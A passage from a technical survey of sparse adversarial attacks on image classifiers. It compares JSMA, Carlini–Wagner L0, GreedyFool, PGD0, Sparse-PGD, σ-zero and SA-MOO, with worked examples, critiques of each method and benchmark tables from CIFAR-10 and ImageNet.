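The importance score in Carlini's code also differs from the formula in the paper. The code multiplies the absolute change in a pixel by the absolute gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, with respect to the tanh variable. Once the attack has succeeded, f is normally zero and flat, so only the distance term contributes to the gradient. For a greyscale pixel changed by δ to a new value p, the score is then δ² × 4p(1 − p). A pixel raised from 0 to 0.5 scores 0.25, while one raised from 0 to 0.99 scores only 0.04, although it has changed more. The program may therefore discard strongly changed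 pixels early, so its results are an imperfect test of the gradient rule.

### Results against the saliency-map attack

The main competing attack in 2016 was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, which starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it. For every pair of input values, JSMA uses gradients to estimate how much raising both would change the target class's score (α) and the combined score of all the other classes (β). It considers only pairs with α above zero and β below zero, picks the pair with the largest −αβ, and sets both values to their maximum. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of changes.

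Carlini and Wagner ran both attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. They tested JSMA with gradients of the logits and with gradients of the probabilities. The table gives the mean number of changes in successful attacks.

| Dataset | Target class | L0 attack | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST | Random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
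| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |
| ImageNet | Any wrong class | 48 | Failed | Failed |
| ImageNet | Random | 410 | Failed | Failed |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 5,200 | Failed | Failed |

The L0 attack succeeded on every image. JSMA could not run on ImageNet, because a 299 × 299 image has about 2³⁶ pairs of values to compare at each step. Carlini and Wagner normally count pixels, but they relaxed this rule when comparing their attack with ones that count colour channels separately, so the CIFAR-10 figures may count channel values rather than pixels.

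JSMA changes a pair of pixels by the full amount as soon as it picks them, and it never reverses a change. Its logit version also treats a rise in any other class's logit as equally harmful. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 and another class's by 15, JSMA may reject it, even if that other class has no chance of being predicted.

Part of the gap came from restrictions in JSMA that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) later removed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. They let the attack aim at any wrong class and both raise and lower values. On MNIST, the average number of changes fell from 34.8 to 14.9 and the L2 norm from 4.32 to 3.04. On CIFAR-10, the number of changes fell from 34.7 to 17.4 and the norm from 3.01 to 2.16. The original version made more changes than it needed, so choosing better ones reduced both norms.

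When Croce and Hein tested the attacks on different networks in 2019, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 87.9% of MNIST images and changed a median of 44 pixels, barely fewer than JSMA's 46. On CIFAR-10 its median was 11 pixels, against JSMA's 47. Croce and Hein's own CornerSearch, which tests single-pixel changes and then combines the most promising, changed a median of 7 pixels on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. It used only the network's output scores, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients.

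Implementations also vary. Dong and colleagues used different software and measured a median of 13 pixels for JSMA on the same type of CIFAR-10 network, so small differences between papers mean little.

### GreedyFool: adding pixels, then removing some

Dong and colleagues' GreedyFool starts with no pixels selected, as JSMA does, but adds a removal stage. It chooses pixels using the gradient and a distortion map, which estimates how visible a change would be at each pixel. One network produces the map, and a second classifies images as originals or copies with noise added where the map allows it. GreedyFool never selects from the 30% of pixels where changes would be most visible. It gives full weight to the 25% where changes would be least visible and partial weight to those in between.

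Once the label flips, GreedyFool removes the smallest pixel changes and rescales the rest, which takes less computation than the Carlini–Wagner re-optimisation it replaces. The remaining changes can grow to compensate for a removal, but they all grow by the same factor, except where they hit a limit. In a linear classifier, this rescaling recovers the best perturbation on the remaining pixels if the starting point was L2-optimal. In a network, it can fall short because the change to one pixel might need to grow more than the changes to its neighbours.

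GreedyFool keeps the smallest size that works, which also removes slack. But when pixels can take any value, the attack tries 255 sizes before it marks a pixel as necessary. Confirming 27 necessary pixels therefore takes 6,885 evaluations of the network, which is a lot when the query budget is small.

Dong and colleagues report both norms for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network. The cap is the largest change they allowed to any value, on the 0-to-255 scale.

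| Attack | Cap | Pixels changed | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | None | 26,943 | 0.46 |
| SparseFool | 255 | 81 | 2.87 |
| GreedyFool | 255 | 27 | 2.66 |
| SparseFool | 10 | 642 | 0.59 |
| GreedyFool | 10 | 222.5 | 0.51 |
| GreedyFool | 5 | 472 | 0.36 |
| GreedyFool | 2.5 | 1,121 | 0.28 |

The cap lets the attacker control the trade-off between the L0 and L2 norms, which the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack does not. Lowering the cap from 255 to 10 multiplied the number of changed pixels by eight but cut the L2 norm by about four fifths.

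With a cap of 5, GreedyFool scored lower than the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on both measures. The L2 attack must therefore have stopped before reaching the smallest dense perturbation on many images. Dong and colleagues ran it with four values of c and 100 steps for each, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used 20 values and 10,000 steps when they compared objectives. The L2 attack's count of 26,943 pixels, about 30% of the image, is low for a dense attack because rounding erased its smallest changes.

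GreedyFool's advantage is less clear when the attacker needs a particular label. With no limit on how much each pixel could change, it produced a randomly chosen target label on 43.6% of ImageNet images using at most 400 pixels, and on 84.9% using at most 1,000. The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack averaged 410 pixels on the same type of network, but on different images.

### Binary search over a sorted list

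Testing changes one at a time is slow when there are hundreds. The attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) sorts the changes by estimated effect and uses binary search to find how many of the weakest it can remove. For 500 changes, this takes about nine tests.

Neurons in a spiking network communicate in pulses that are either on or off, and the inputs in these experiments are binary too. They come from cameras that record changes in brightness, stored as frames of zeros and ones. Every change the attacker makes is therefore a flip of size 1, so ranking the changes by size is useless. The L2 norm is also the square root of the L0 norm, so the attacker cannot lower one by raising the other.

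A pulse has no useful gradient, so the attack substitutes a smooth curve called PDSG (potential-dependent surrogate gradient), which it fits to the spread of the neurons' internal voltages. It uses the resulting gradients to shortlist flips, then tries each one separately and records how much the loss changes. It adds the flips that help and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it sorts all the flips by their recorded effects, smallest first, and searches for the longest run from the start of the list that it can undo while keeping the wrong label.

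If the effects simply add up and the records are accurate, this removes as many flips as possible, because undoing any other group of the same size would weaken the attack at least as much. But the attack records each effect while it is still adding flips, and later additions can change it. Suppose four flips A, B, C and D, in that recorded order, now lower the score by 3, 1, 1 and 5, and the attack needs a total of 8. Undoing A leaves 7, which is too little, so the search removes nothing, even though undoing both B and C would leave 8. Testing the flips one at a time would keep A and remove B and C, but would take four tests instead of two.

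Binary search also assumes that if undoing the first 50 flips restores the correct label, undoing the first 100 will too. This can be false because one flip may counteract another, so that undoing both preserves the wrong label but undoing only one does not. If the search tests a length that restores the correct label, it discards every longer run without testing it.

On CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with such a camera, the complete attack fooled the network on 82 of 100 test inputs with fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the input values. With no limit on flips, it always succeeded and used a median of 303, compared with 491 for SpikeFool, an adaptation of SparseFool. Tests of both attacks with and without the removal stage show that it accounts for only part of this. The GreedyFool rows use a cap of 10, and the spiking row uses an ordinary surrogate gradient instead of PDSG.

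| Attack | Mean changes, before | Mean changes, after | Median, before | Median, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool, no distortion map | 537.1 | 426.8 | 188 | 161 |
| GreedyFool, with distortion map | 607.2 | 552.1 | 243.5 | 222.5 |
| Spiking-network attack | 567.8 | 521.3 | 389.5 | 351.5 |

Removal cut the mean by 8% to 21%. These gains are modest because both attacks had already selected their changes carefully, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack starts with the whole image and gets nearly all of its sparsity from removal.

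JSMA, the Carlini–Wagner attack and GreedyFool all use a hand-made rule to judge which pixels are important. *AutoAdversary* criticises this approach, arguing that no such rule suits every case and that an attack should learn which pixels to change while it optimises the changes.

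## PGD0 and σ-zero: keeping a fixed or learned set of pixels

An attack can choose pixels and adjust their values in the same search by pruning its perturbation after every gradient step. Croce and Hein's PGD0 keeps changes to a fixed number of pixels each time. σ-zero keeps every change above a threshold that rises and falls during the search, so the number of changes is not fixed in advance.

### Projecting onto k pixels

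Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches a set of allowed images for the one with the highest loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Each iteration takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then projects the result onto the set by replacing it with the closest allowed image. If the limit is on the L2 norm, projection only scales down a perturbation that exceeds the limit, so a dense perturbation stays dense.

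Croce and Hein changed the allowed set to images that differ from the original x in at most k pixels and have all their values between 0 and 1. Starting from x′ = x, PGD0 repeats

z = x′ + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, then x′ = P_k(z).

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the changes in one step add up to η in absolute value. P_k is the projection. It has an exact solution because the squared distance from z to any candidate image is a sum of separate costs, one per pixel, and each pixel offers only two sensible choices:

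1. Leave the pixel at its original value. The cost is Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)², where j runs over the colour channels.
2. Change it to the closest allowed value, z*ᵢⱼ, which is zᵢⱼ clipped to between 0 and 1. The cost is Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − z*ᵢⱼ)².

The gain from changing pixel i is the first quantity minus the second. The closest allowed image therefore uses the clipped values for the k pixels with the largest gains and the original values everywhere else.

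If no value needs clipping, the second cost is zero and the gain is just the pixel's squared change, so PGD0 keeps the k pixels that have changed most. Clipping can change this ranking. Suppose a step moves one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.9 and another from 0.3 to 0.8. The first has moved twice as far, but clipping moves it back by 0.9 to 1.0, so its gain is 1.0² − 0.9² = 0.19. The second needs no clipping, so its gain is 0.5² = 0.25 and it ranks higher.

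If a step would move a single value by a, but the value has room to move only by b, the gain is b(2a − b). When a is much larger than b, this is close to 2ab, twice the product of the full step and the available room. In a linear classifier, ranking by this product matches the ranking that changes the fewest dimensions, which multiplies each dimension's weight by how far it can move. PGD0 can come close to this ranking when its steps are large. Croce and Hein used η ≈ 118 when they trained networks with PGD0, so a step would move a value with 1% of the total gradient by 1.18, more than the whole range.

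PGD0 uses the L2 norm only as the distance that defines "closest" in the projection. The range of pixel values still limits the norm to √(3k) when k pixels of a colour image change, but for 20 pixels that limit is 7.7, far above those usual in L2 tests.

### Pruning at every step

In the linear example with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and an original score of 5, the best dense perturbation is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Cutting it to two dimensions at the end leaves changes of 0.8 and 0.4, which lower the score by only 4, so the original label returns. PGD0 with k = 2 makes the cut after every step, so later steps enlarge the two remaining changes until they reach 1.0 and 0.5, where the input crosses the boundary.

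PGD0 continues past that point because it maximises the loss for a fixed number of iterations. If each value can move by at most 1, both changes grow to 1.0, and the L2 norm reaches 1.41 although 1.12 would have been enough. A binary search back towards the original image would reduce this excess.

Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that cutting the finished perturbations of SparseFool or GreedyFool to a fixed number of pixels drastically lowers their success. PGD0 avoids this by pruning during the search, but they found that it is very likely to get stuck on a poor set of pixels. They and Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, attribute this to the allowed set not being convex, which means that a straight line between two allowed images can leave the set. If only one pixel may change (k = 1), an attacker can change pixel A or pixel B, but every image between those two changes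 both and so is not allowed. To switch from A to B, the search has to give up what it gained by changing A.

The projection also favours the pixels already chosen. Suppose k = 1 and the first step moves A by 0.30 and B by 0.25. PGD0 keeps A and resets B to zero. If the next step adds 0.05 to A and 0.30 to B, their totals are 0.35 and 0.30, so PGD0 keeps A again, even though a small change to B now helps six times as much as the same change to A. Because B is reset after each step, it can replace A only if a single step moves it further than A has moved in total. Large steps make this easier, and restarting from random points gives the search other chances to choose different pixels.

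Croce and Hein ran PGD0 with 20 iterations and 10 random restarts on 1,000 images from each dataset. On MNIST it beat all the other attacks they tested when k was at least 4. On CIFAR-10 it beat SparseFool and came close to CornerSearch, their slower score-based attack. It took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one value of k, compared with 3.6 seconds for CornerSearch and 283 seconds for the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack. However, an attacker who wants the smallest k has to rerun PGD0 for each value.

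PGD0 did worse on larger images. On a version of ImageNet with the classes merged into nine groups, and with a limit of 100 pixels, PGD0 had a success rate of 39.3%, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

### Sparse-PGD: positions and sizes apart

Zhong and Liu's attack stores the positions and sizes of the changes separately. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The tensor p holds a proposed change for every colour value in the image, and the mask m holds a 1 for each of the k pixels in use and a 0 for the rest. A pixel that drops out of the mask keeps its proposed change in p, so it doesn't restart from zero if it returns.

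Gradients cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, so the attack gives each pixel a continuous score m̃ and puts the k pixels with the highest scores in the mask. In each iteration it

- moves the entries of p by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips them so that the pixel values stay valid;
- moves the scores m̃ along their own gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, multiplied by p and by the slope of a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that maps the scores to between 0 and 1);
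- picks the top k pixels again.

The score therefore rises when the product of the gradient and the proposed change is positive. Carlini and Wagner use the same product to decide which pixel to remove, but here it also affects the scores of pixels that are currently switched off.

That rating can mislead when the proposed change has the wrong sign. The exact gradient for p is zero outside the mask, so a pixel that has never been in the mask keeps its random initial value in p. Suppose that value is +0.4, but the loss would rise only if the pixel became darker. The product of the loss gradient and the proposed change is then negative, so the score falls and the pixel stays out of the mask, although a change of −0.4 would have helped. Zhong and Liu instead use an "unprojected" gradient, which replaces the mask with the sigmoid of the scores. Because the sigmoid is always positive and the update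 uses only the gradient's sign, the update changes every entry of p, including those outside the mask. The proposed change then drifts towards the right sign, and the pixel can enter the mask.

The exact gradient concentrates on the pixels in use, and the unprojected gradient explores more widely, so Zhong and Liu run the attack once with each. They also randomise the scores whenever the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row and the attack has not succeeded, because small changes in the scores often leave the top k unchanged.

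With a budget of 20 pixels, PGD0 reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.4%, and both versions of Sparse-PGD reduced it to zero. The gap was wider on eight networks trained to resist dense perturbations, where accuracy was 17.2% to 31.8% under PGD0 and 6.3% to 15.8% under Sparse-PGD with the exact gradient.

Sparse-PGD does not limit the L2 norm by default, since the proposed changes can use the whole range. An optional cap on the largest change bounds the L2 norm indirectly. For a circular patch of 208 pixels on ImageNet photographs, a cap of 8/255 keeps the norm below about 0.8, and a cap of 64/255 keeps it below 6.3. With the exact gradient, the attack reduced a network's accuracy from 83.0% to 47.2% under the first cap and to 9.0% under the second. With a larger patch of 1,747 pixels in the shape of a letter "A", it cut accuracy to 3.8% even under the 8/255 cap.

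### σ-zero: a smooth count and a moving threshold

σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, looks for the smallest number of changed values instead of accepting a limit k. It replaces the L0 norm with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged value contributes 0, and a large change contributes almost 1. For example, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, one of 0.03 as 0.47 and one of 0.01 as 0.09. Unlike the true count, this sum has a gradient everywhere.

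The attack minimises this sum divided by n, the number of values in the image, plus a loss. While the network still gives the correct label, the loss is the correct class's lead in the logits plus 1. Once the label is wrong, the loss is zero and the attack only reduces the sum. The search alternates between crossing the decision boundary and making the perturbation sparser, with no constant like Carlini and Wagner's c to tune.

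Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Take a step of size η, starting at 1, and clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1.
3. Set to zero every change smaller than the threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
5. If the image is adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η. Otherwise lower it by the same amount.

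The attack returns the adversarial image with the fewest changes among those it has found. In the linear example, the first step proposes changes of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The threshold removes the change of 0.25, and the other three lower the score by 6, which is enough.

When the search starts removing changes, the smooth count pulls the smallest remaining ones hardest toward zero. For changes well above √σ ≈ 0.03, the pull is roughly proportional to 1/δ³, so a change of 0.3 gets about eight times the pull of a change of 0.6. The smaller change then shrinks below the threshold and is removed. This amounts to ranking dimensions by the size of their changes, but the next attempt to cross the boundary can bring back a useful dimension that was removed by mistake.

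σ-zero's objective does not include the L2 norm. A squared L2 penalty would shrink the largest changes most, while σ-zero barely changes them and removes small ones. With the threshold at 0.3, a perturbation of 11 values has an L2 norm between 1.0 and 3.3.

Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the attack to see what each contributes. The table gives the median number of changed values, out of 3,072, on two CIFAR-10 networks.

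| Parts in use | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth count only | 3,004 | 3,064 |
| Smooth count, fixed threshold | 505 | 144 |
| Smooth count, moving threshold | 65 | 46 |
| Smooth count, fixed threshold, normalised gradient | 32 | 21 |
| All parts | 32 | 20 |

The smooth count on its own changes nearly every value slightly, so the sparsity comes from the threshold. Moving the threshold matters much less once the attack normalises the gradient. Cinà and colleagues call every part essential, but they did not test the attack without the smooth count, so these figures do not show how much the smooth count adds to simple thresholding.

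### Results on adversarially trained networks

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero mostly on networks that had gone through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. They compared it with two attacks that can minimise several norms. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that is already adversarial and follows the decision boundary towards the original, while the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) uses gradient steps that take little compute. Each attack had 1,000 iterations and could change colour channels independently.

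| Dataset | Norm in adversarial training | Median changes, σ-zero | Median changes, Brendel–Bethge | Median changes, FMN | Seconds, σ-zero | Seconds, Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 11 | 16 | 26 | 0.73 | 4.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 15 | 17 | 33 | 1.41 | 3.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, network A | 32 | 34 | 52 | 0.43 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, network B | 20 | 22 | 34 | 0.42 | 3.03 |
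| ImageNet | None | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1.18 | 231.67 |
| ImageNet | L∞, network A | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2.75 | 182.65 |
| ImageNet | L∞, network B | 23 | 31 | 58 | 5.72 | 178.06 |

σ-zero found an adversarial example for every image in these tests. Its advantage over Brendel–Bethge in sparsity is often small, but it is much faster, especially on ImageNet. The medians are less useful for comparing networks, because they include images that the network already got wrong, which count as zero changes. ImageNet network A misclassifies 37% of ordinary images, compared with 23% for the undefended network, and this lowers its median.

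To compare σ-zero with attacks that need a fixed limit on the number of changed values, Cinà and colleagues stopped σ-zero as soon as it met that limit. These are the success rates on the same CIFAR-10 networks with at most 50 changed values.

| Norm in adversarial training | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, exact gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 59.7% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 95.3% |
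| L2 | 59.2% | 88.2% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| L1, network A | 36.2% | 58.6% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| L1, network B | 45.0% | 75.9% | 84.6% | 82.7% |

PGD0 does much worse here, although it reached 99.9% on one MNIST network at the same limit, compared with 99.98% for σ-zero. On four ImageNet networks with a limit of 100 values, σ-zero beat the better version of Sparse-PGD by 4 to 13 percentage points.

Cinà and colleagues present σ-zero as needing no tuning, and the same settings worked on all the networks above, but not on two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse perturbations. On one of these, the usual settings gave a median of 144 changes, compared with 32 for FMN. Raising σ to 1 and lowering the initial threshold to 0.1 cut the median to 27. With σ = 1, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.083, close to its square, 0.09. For small changes, the "count" is then nearly the squared L2 norm, so the sparsity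 has to come from the threshold.

### Lp norms between 1 and 2

An attacker can also encourage sparsity by limiting the perturbation's Lp norm with p close to 1. The Lp norm is (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is the L2 norm at p = 2 and the sum of the absolute changes at p = 1. For a linear classifier with no limits on individual values, the most effective perturbation of a given Lp norm changes each dimension in proportion to |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), which is |wᵢ| at p = 2 and |wᵢ|² at p = 1.5. As p approaches 1, almost all of the change goes to the dimensions with the largest weights.

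In the example, the perturbation at p = 1.5 that just reaches the boundary is about (0.99, 0.25, 0.25, 0.06). Its L2 norm is 1.05, only 5% above the minimum, and most of the change is in the first dimension. But all four dimensions still change, so the L0 norm is still 4.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure sparsity by how unevenly the perturbation is distributed. They use the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, (√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)/(√n − 1). The Hoyer measure is 0 when all the changes are equal in size and 1 when only one is nonzero. In the example, it is 0.20 for the L2-optimal perturbation and 0.53 for the one at p = 1.5.

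They attacked nine network architectures on four image datasets, with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For each p they chose the size limit that cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level, to make the attacks equally effective. Averaged over networks and datasets, both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3, not at p = 1, and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Smoothness, meaning how little the changes vary between neighbouring pixels, stopped improving at about 1.4. The best balance between sparsity and smoothness lay between 1.3 and 1.5.

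Only p = 2 bounds the L2 norm directly. For smaller p, the L2 norm never exceeds the Lp norm, so a limit on the Lp norm also limits the L2 norm. That limit differs for each p, however, and the study compares sparsity with smoothness, not with L2 norms.

The choice of optimiser mattered too. At p = 1, Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD, a version of PGD for the L1 norm. For every larger p they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which repeatedly solves the linear problem described above, with limits on the pixel values, and needs no projection. They also ran Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01, where the norm is almost the same as at p = 1. L1-APGD still changed more pixels on most networks. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but the pixel counts and the conclusions agree that L1-APGD was less sparse.)

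Duhme and colleagues offer this switch of optimiser as the main reason sparsity did not keep rising towards p = 1. The switch can explain a drop at p = 1 itself, but Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced every other point on the curve, including those between 1.01 and 1.3, so the peak at 1.3 needs another explanation.

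## SA-MOO: reducing the count and the size together

PGD0 and σ-zero control how many values change but do not directly control the L2 norm. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, include both norms in the search from the start. Their attack, SA-MOO, uses only the model's output probabilities. They argue that it is difficult to reach a small L0 norm by greedily removing pixels from a perturbation, as GreedyFool does, and that an attack should look for few and small changes while it is still trying to change the label.

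### From three objectives to two

The attack tries to reduce the loss, the L2 norm and the L0 norm. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score, so it is negative when the rival scores higher. In a targeted attack, the loss is the cross-entropy of the target class, which falls as the target's probability rises.

SA-MOO can change each colour value only by −1, 0 or 1. As in the attack on spiking networks, every nonzero change has size 1, so a perturbation that changes D dimensions has an L2 norm of √D. Since the L0 and L2 norms rise and fall together, Williams and Li drop L0 as a separate objective. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* also starts with three objectives for its evolutionary attack and then reformulates the problem, but there the two norms agree only in some cases.

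The agreement isn't exact in SA-MOO either. Adding 1 to a value of 0.7 gives 1.7, which is clipped to 1, so the real change is 0.3. Three values that each rise from 0.9 to 1 give an L2 norm of 0.17, less than that of a single change of 0.5. Another mismatch is that the results count pixels, while D counts channel values. Changing one channel in each of five pixels gives a norm of √5 ≈ 2.24, and changing three channels in each of two pixels gives √6 ≈ 2.45. The attack would rank the first perturbation as better, although it alters more pixels.

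Restricting the values also prevents fine adjustment. In the linear example, SA-MOO would end with the same two full-size changes as PGD0 and could not shrink the second to 0.5 to remove the slack.

### Random replacement

Much of SA-MOO's search comes from Sparse-RS, a score-based attack by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022). Sparse-RS picks k pixels at random and sets each colour channel in them to 0 or 1. At every step it swaps some of these pixels for others, with new random colours, and keeps the result if the loss falls. It always uses all k pixels and stops at the first success. With 150 pixels, it fooled one ImageNet network on every image, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. Zhong and Liu include it in a suite of attacks for testing robustness to sparse perturbations, alongside two versions of Sparse-PGD.

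SA-MOO keeps two candidate perturbations instead of one:

1. Initialisation: choose k random pixels for each candidate, with k = 24 on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet. Set the change in each colour channel to 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to −1 or 1.
2. Crossover: in each candidate, replace up to 10% of the pixels with pixels from the other candidate, along with their changes.
3. Mutation: replace a share of the pixels with random new ones and draw new changes for them. The share shrinks as the attack uses up its queries.
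4. Selection: query the model on the two new candidates, rank them together with the two old ones, and keep the best two.

Each round costs two queries, so a budget of 1,000 allows about 500 rounds. Williams and Li found that leaving out crossover made no difference to the results. With only two candidates, the pair soon become similar and have little left to exchange, so nearly all the improvement comes from mutation.

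No step directly reduces the number of pixels. Mutation replaces pixels one for one, and a pixel normally keeps its original colour only if all three of its changes are 0, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 2.7%. A new CIFAR-10 candidate therefore changes about 23 of its 24 pixels, and selection can lower this number only when chance produces candidates with more unchanged pixels.

SA-MOO also has no importance score. It evaluates whole perturbations and keeps no record of how individual pixels perform. BruSLeAttack, a later score-based attack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, *BRUSLEATTACK*, 2024), counts how often it has used each pixel and how often removing that pixel failed to improve the loss. It is more likely to keep pixels that have proved hard to replace. It fixes the colours in advance, so it searches only for positions. BruSLeAttack limits the number of pixels but not the L2 norm.

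### Comparing candidates

Selection depends on a rule for deciding which of two candidates is better:

- An adversarial candidate beats one that is not adversarial.
- If both are adversarial, the one with the smaller L2 norm wins.
- If neither is adversarial, the one with the lower loss wins.

Ordinary multi-objective methods use Pareto ranking instead. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The four candidates below, with invented numbers, show how this ranking can go wrong.

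| Candidate | Loss | L2 norm | Adversarial? | Rank in SA-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | No | 3 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | No | 4 |
| C | −0.1 | 4 | Yes | 1 |
| D | −2.0 | 6 | Yes | 2 |

Under Pareto ranking, C beats A, but B, C and D tie for first place. B survives because its norm is small, although it is the furthest from changing the label. An unchanged image would also survive, since nothing can have a smaller norm. D survives because its loss is low, although lowering the loss after the label has changed only increases the margin. If the search keeps only two candidates, it could keep B and D and discard C, the best of the four.

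Williams and Li tested SA-MOO with both rules. On a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, Pareto ranking cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 86.5% to 9.0%, but that of untargeted attacks only from 91.5% to 87.3%. This is likely because a targeted attack usually needs a longer run of improvements in the loss, during which small but useless perturbations can take up places in the population.

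Under SA-MOO's rule, one of any two candidates wins unless they tie, so the attack moves towards a single best perturbation, although Williams and Li describe it as searching for a set of trade-offs. An attacker has no setting for directly choosing to accept more changed pixels in exchange for a smaller L2 norm, or the reverse.

### The rival attacks

Sparse-RS normally ignores the L2 norm, so Williams and Li adapted it for their tests by allowing zero changes and using SA-MOO's comparison rule. The other attacks in the comparison, GreedyFool, SAPF and the homotopy attack, use gradients.

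SAPF, published by Yanbo Fan and colleagues in 2020, splits the perturbation into a set of sizes and a mask of zeros and ones, much as Sparse-PGD later did. It fixes how many entries the mask can switch on and optimises the mask and sizes together.

The homotopy attack of Zhu, Chen and Wang (*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, 2021) adds a penalty λ‖δ‖₀ to the loss. It starts with λ large enough to discourage almost any change, then lowers it in stages until the attack succeeds. Each stage starts from the sparse perturbation found in the previous one. A value stays changed only if its gain, the same quantity PGD0 uses to rank pixels, exceeds a threshold proportional to λ, so the attack doesn't need a fixed k. The attack normally caps the size of each change, but Williams and Li removed this cap and GreedyFool's because SA-MOO has none.

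### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Williams and Li attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network, allowing each attack up to 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. The targeted tests on CIFAR-10 used five target classes per image.

The labels in the caption for the results on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks appear to be swapped. The caption labels the upper half untargeted and the lower half targeted, but SA-MOO succeeds on 44.2% of attempts in the upper half and 84.4% in the lower half for the same network, and targeted attacks are harder. The upper half also contains the collapse under Pareto ranking that Williams and Li attribute to targeted attacks. The table below corrects the labels and adds the conventionally trained network. L0 counts pixels, and the L2 figures are as printed.

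| Network | Attack | Untargeted success | L0 | L2 | Targeted success | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | SA-MOO | 84.4% | 15.0 | 8.00 | 44.2% | 18.4 | 11.92 |
| Adversarially trained | SA-MOO, Pareto ranking | 82.5% | 19.6 | 8.07 | 8.6% | 23.5 | 21.06 |
| Adversarially trained | Adapted Sparse-RS | 83.5% | 21.1 | 14.33 | 44.2% | 21.2 | 14.37 |
| Adversarially trained | SAPF | 49.2% | 57.8 | 9.94 | 7.4% | 69.5 | 13.02 |
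| Adversarially trained | Homotopy | 23.2% | 73.3 | 4.16 | 13.8% | 140.7 | 11.81 |
| Adversarially trained | GreedyFool | 16.5% | 1,000.0 | 0.10 | 2.4% | 1,000.5 | 0.10 |
| Conventional | SA-MOO | 91.5% | 18.9 | 7.81 | 86.5% | 19.0 | 10.83 |
| Conventional | SA-MOO, Pareto ranking | 87.3% | 20.2 | 15.36 | 9.0% | 19.4 | 6.11 |
| Conventional | Adapted Sparse-RS | 90.1% | 20.3 | 13.65 | 84.4% | 21.9 | 15.02 |
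| Conventional | SAPF | 65.2% | 104.5 | 28.31 | 27.6% | 115.0 | 28.99 |
| Conventional | Homotopy | 35.0% | 52.6 | 3.89 | 27.5% | 130.3 | 10.91 |
| Conventional | GreedyFool | 56.5% | 1,016.1 | 0.16 | 36.9% | 1,016.1 | 0.16 |

A second adversarially trained network gave similar results, with SA-MOO succeeding on 76.9% of untargeted and 39.1% of targeted attempts.

On ImageNet, Williams and Li ran only untargeted attacks. These are the results for one conventional and one adversarially trained network.

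| Attack | Conventional: success | L0 | L2 | Adversarially trained: success | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 98.2% | 113.4 | 40.51 | 99.2% | 134.0 | 45.25 |
| SA-MOO, Pareto ranking | 98.2% | 133.9 | 68.48 | 99.1% | 135.7 | 67.61 |
| Adapted Sparse-RS | 97.7% | 135.1 | 60.10 | 97.2% | 146.7 | 65.89 |
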